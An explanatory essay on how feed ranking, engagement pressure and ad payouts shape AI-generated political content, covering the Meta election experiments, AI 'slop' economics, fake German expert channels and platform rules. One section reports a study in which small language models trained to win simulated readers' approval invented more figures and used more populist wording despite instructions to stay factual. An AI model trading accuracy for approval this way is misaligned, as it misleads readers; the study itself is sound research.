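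### What people see and what they think

The best evidence that ranking has little effect on attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues report that replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Reducing posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarisation or attitudes.

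So the Meta experiments support the claim that ranking changes what people see. The simulation and Farrell and Shalizi's argument address the remaining dispute about exposure, which is how much of the division in people's feeds would be there anyway. Neither tests whether people change their minds.

The experiments' findings on attitudes conflict less than they seem to. The Meta researchers found no effect when they switched an algorithm off for people who were used to it, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues when they did the same on X. Attitudes did change when people switched X's algorithm on, or when researchers directly changed the amount of hostility in the feed. Milli and colleagues found that ordinary ranking immediately affected feelings about the other side, but they asked people after each tweet, and those reactions may not last. The Meta researchers measured attitudes between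 two weeks and three months after their experiment began. The experiments on X measured warmth, anger and views on current politics, so they don't show whether ranking leads anyone to support violence.

All of these experiments may also miss how ranking affects the people who write the posts. Suppose a politician has learned that insults attract replies and therefore reach more people. If one reader switches to a chronological feed, the politician keeps insulting opponents, and the reader still sees the insults, but in a different order. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may shape opinion indirectly, by changing what people post. To measure that, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community and see whether its members began to write differently.

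## What happens when AI content is tuned or paid for attention?

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models to win the approval of simulated readers, then checked what else had changed in their writing. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on human writers. But people who earn money from views face a similar pressure, and investigators have traced several networks that use AI to produce political videos and fake news for views.

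### Training a model on likes

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, are free to download. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote competing posts about it, with instructions to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different personalities, and each reader picked a post. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning posts. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou used the same method for sales pitches and for campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates for Congress.

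After the second kind of training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and Llama's did so in 52.4 per cent. GPT-4o then looked for problems in what the models wrote about 1,024 new articles or candidates.

| Share of texts with the problem | Model | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with figures not in the article | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
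| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging dangerous or illegal acts | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist wording | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

The study's most striking claim is that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The disinformation figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent under the same training. The average for the two models rose from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent.

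"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here, because GPT-4o flagged any figure missing from the source article. This method catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model writing the post had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim that contains no number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Qwen produced more invented figures after one kind of training and slightly fewer after the other, while Llama produced fewer after both. But even before training, Llama's rate of invented figures was 7.8 per cent in the first experiment and 5.9 per cent in the second, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

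The increase in populist wording is small but more consistent. It appeared in all eight comparisons, exceeding the untrained rate by 6 to 13 per cent with the first readers and by 14 to 25 per cent with the second. Populist wording here means phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". Mainstream politicians use these all the time, so the result concerns the tone of campaigning more than extremism.

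Only the sales task had human judges. Thirty-eight people compared product descriptions and chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The simulated shoppers therefore predicted real shoppers' taste quite well. Nobody has checked whether people also prefer the posts with invented figures or the populist campaign statements. El and Zou point out that real readers have information the simulated readers lack and may punish a false claim.

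The experiment suggests that a model rewarded for approval can learn bad behaviour even when it is instructed to be truthful, but whether it does depends on the model and the audience. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to make free models more persuasive reduced their accuracy by a similarly small amount.

A small operator could do such training, since one run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on election material but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

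### How views become money

A page owner can get much the same result without training anything, by posting many kinds of AI video and making more of whatever gets views. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a Columbia University report on mass-produced AI content ("slop"), describes a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who did this. In late 2025 he tried motivational videos, then videos of a man turning into a snake, whales falling from the sky and lions attacking people in Paris. In December he switched to fake breaking news. His video of an imaginary coup in France got more than 12 million views on Facebook. President Macron tried to have it taken down, but Meta refused.

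Most large platforms sell advertising and share the income with the people whose posts attract viewers. The income per view depends mainly on where the viewer lives. Weedon and colleagues report YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. A creator who keeps half would earn 50 cents per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $3 in the United States, assuming a US rate of $6.

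The number of views a video needs to break even is its cost divided by the payment per view. The table assumes a person's work on a video costs $300. An AI script costs a cent or two, so the $3 total for the AI video leaves plenty for the voice and pictures.

| | Views needed, American audience | Views needed, Pakistani audience |
|---|---|---|
| Video made by a person ($300) | 100,000 | 600,000 |
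| Video made with AI ($3) | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The AI producer can also make a profit without knowing in advance which videos will succeed. A thousand videos cost $3,000. If 990 of them earn nothing and ten get 200,000 American views each, the income is $6,000 and the profit $3,000. Anyone who made the same thousand videos by hand would lose $294,000. Weedon and colleagues describe organised groups taking this approach with "edgy" material that stays just inside the rules. They post a lot of it, see which kind the ranking promotes, and then put their resources into that kind.

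Channels that post AI videos can make a lot of money if they become popular. Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, reports an estimate by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. Among 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels, Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI videos. Together they had 63 billion views and earned perhaps $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. But Kapwing looked only at popular channels, so the average leaves out the many that failed.

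None of this gives producers a particular reason to choose politics, let alone extreme politics. Some of the best-documented AI channels make cartoons for toddlers (one posted up to 50 videos a day) or three-hour histories of medieval peasants. A producer who wants only money will turn to politics when it draws more views than cartoons, or views from richer countries. American politics can do both. Weedon and colleagues mention a medical student who made thousands of dollars from AI-generated young women who supported Donald Trump.

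The French coup video earned its teenage maker €7 from 12 million views. At the report's YouTube rate for France, €4 to €5 per 1,000 views, advertisers would have paid around €50,000 for that many views. Dozens of countries have long been excluded from the platforms' payment schemes, and creators there advise one another on how to make it look as though they are in Europe or North America. The teenager also used his page, which grew to more than 279,000 followers, to sell lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour.

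### German experts who don't exist

*This Expert Does Not Exist* (Frühwirth, 2026) describes 47 YouTube channels on which AI-generated presenters posed as political analysts. Frühwirth could examine 38 of them. The research came from CeMAS, a German organisation that monitors extremism and disinformation, and reached a wider audience in September 2026 through Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos*.

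*Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that the 38 channels published 1,876 videos between December 2025 and early August 2026. The videos got about 7.55 million views and 29,399 comments. About 93 per cent dealt with politics or world affairs, and 795 covered German domestic politics. Those 795 repeatedly discussed the country's supposedly unstoppable decline, the failure of its government and the rise of the far-right AfD. Many of the videos may have contained no false statements.

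The channels shared some of their presenters, had similar registration dates and made the same design mistakes, so one group probably ran them. A video about how the clips were made showed software in Cyrillic script and a keyboard with both alphabets. This points to Russian speakers but not to the Russian state. Nobody knows who paid for the work or whether the aim was money, influence or both.

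Money is a plausible motive. If the channels qualified for payments, and German views are worth about as much as French ones, half the advertising income would be roughly €17,000, or €9 a video. That is too little to support a newsroom. But if each video cost €3 to make, the network would have spent about €5,600 and made a profit of €11,000 in eight months, which could be worthwhile for one or two people in a poorer country. The figures are equally compatible with propaganda that happens to cover its costs.

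The channels fake agreement among experts, much as AI-run accounts can fake a majority in a discussion. But the average video had only about 4,000 views, and the teenager's one fake coup video had more views than the entire network. Frühwirth found signs that some of the people interacting with the videos were real, though we can't tell from comments whether anyone's politics changed. Her search started from channels about China and geopolitics and left out YouTube's short videos, so the network may be larger than what she found.

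### Other networks and the parties themselves

The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found a much larger business in France, which Weedon and colleagues also describe. He identified more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French, over 300 in English and over 150 in German. Specialists in search rankings run them to get into Google Discover, a personalised news feed on mobile phones, and some earn thousands of euros a day from advertising. They invented stories about French banknotes ceasing to exist and a 25,000-year-old pyramid under a mountain. Google Discover showed such stories to millions of people. The operators are clearly motivated by money, and they seem to choose stories to provoke curiosity or alarm more than to promote any political line.

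Governments may make such material to mock an enemy rather than to earn advertising income. After war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026, Iranian diplomatic accounts posted AI cartoons of Donald Trump falling into a fiery pit and being punched by Jesus. The accounts aimed these posts at Americans and did not try to pass them off as real.

German parties use AI images openly too. According to ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), the social scientist Simon Kruschinski analysed about 69,000 AI-generated posts from 5,000 accounts during the 2025 federal election campaign. AfD accounts published 7 per cent of them.

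Stephanie Geise, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, found three recurring patterns in these posts: flattering stereotypes, hostile stereotypes and attacks on opponents. She argues that far-right parties "have fewer qualms" about ethically dubious methods. Kruschinski's figure isn't enough to confirm this without the AfD's total number of posts, but DRI found that AI content made up a larger share of the AfD's posts than of any other party's.

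If she is right, voluntary restraint is weak because a party that refuses it gains whatever advantage its rivals have given up. Quebec's National Assembly unanimously called on its parties in March 2026 to follow a code that covers labelling and deepfakes, but a party that ignores the code risks only criticism.

### How much of this do people see?

Outsiders can count a channel's views once they find it, but they can't see what share of everyone's feed is AI-made. Weedon and colleagues, whose report grew out of a March 2026 meeting of 20 specialists, call the evidence of wider damage uneven. They note that AI content is less dominant in some areas than public debate implies. Research became harder in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track public Facebook posts.

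Kapwing estimated that low-quality AI videos made up more than 20 per cent of what YouTube showed to new users. But YouTube has no viewing history on which to base a new user's recommendations, so people with a long history may see far less.

It is also unclear what the AI videos replace. One maker of history videos reported that his views had fallen by about 60 per cent in a year and blamed AI competitors. He may be right, but views can fall for many reasons, and only the platform could check what his former audience watched instead. Much less is at stake if AI commentary replaces other bad commentary than if it replaces local journalism.

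The failure of Sora, OpenAI's app for making and watching AI videos, suggests that few people go looking for such videos. Its user count peaked at around a million and then fell below 500,000, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. AI videos do much better when a platform mixes them into a feed of other posts, so their reach depends heavily on the platforms' choices.

### What the platforms changed

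YouTube has changed its rules the most. In mid-2025 it stopped sharing advertising income with channels that clearly mass-produced AI videos. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to flag slop.

In July 2026 YouTube specified three kinds of content that channels lose their payments for uploading in bulk. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026) lists them as low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects. YouTube described this as a clarification of existing rules, according to *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026). In August, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) noted that AI-made videos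 are still welcome if they follow the rules. In December, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that YouTube was ending payments for AI music too.

Other companies have done less to limit AI content, or have promoted it. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos, and Mark Zuckerberg has described such content as the next stage of social media. TikTok has considered letting users choose how much AI content they see, but not letting them block it completely. On Reddit, the volunteers who run each forum decide whether to allow AI content, and many have banned it.

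There is little evidence yet of what these measures achieve. The 16 terminated channels had about 7 per cent as many views as the 278 in Kapwing's count, so removing them wasn't trivial, but their viewers may have moved to similar channels. The German network began publishing in December 2025, months after YouTube's first payment rule, and carried on until at least August. The July rule describes the network's videos almost exactly, but Frühwirth's data end only a few weeks later, too soon to judge whether the rule made a difference.

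How quickly a platform enforces a rule matters as much as how the rule is worded. The average German channel posted 49 videos, which would have cost about €150 at €3 each. On the assumptions above, it would have earned that back after roughly 65,000 views, and it had nearly 200,000. If a platform cuts off payments only after a channel has become popular, the business remains profitable, because the operator can open another channel for very little money.

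Payment rules also don't affect people who are paid some other way. The teenager in Burkina Faso earned his money from lessons, and spam networks on Facebook lead their followers to scams or to websites full of advertisements. A government that publishes propaganda may not want to be paid at all. To limit those producers, a platform has to remove their posts or recommend them less often, as Deezer does with AI music.

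Labels are a gentler option, but they have weaknesses. YouTube relies on creators to declare altered or synthetic material. Wannenmacher notes that its small label doesn't reliably show whether AI changed a detail or invented the whole person. Creators can cover a visible watermark with their own logo. Even an accurate label may not make a message less persuasive. Weedon and colleagues cite an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and others in which labelling a text as AI-generated changed who people thought had written it but not how persuasive they found it.

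Stricter rules also harm some creators they aren't aimed at. Constantin reports complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces that YouTube's measures penalise them too. A mistaken ban can take away such a person's livelihood, whereas a banned content farm loses only one of its many cheap channels.

The ban on payments for AI presenters who discuss sensitive subjects could also harm some of the people with the best reasons to use them. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, media organisations launched a news show in which two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana, read out the work of human reporters. Using artificial presenters protected the reporters from arrest. A rule based only on the presenter and the topic would treat that show the same way as the fake German experts.
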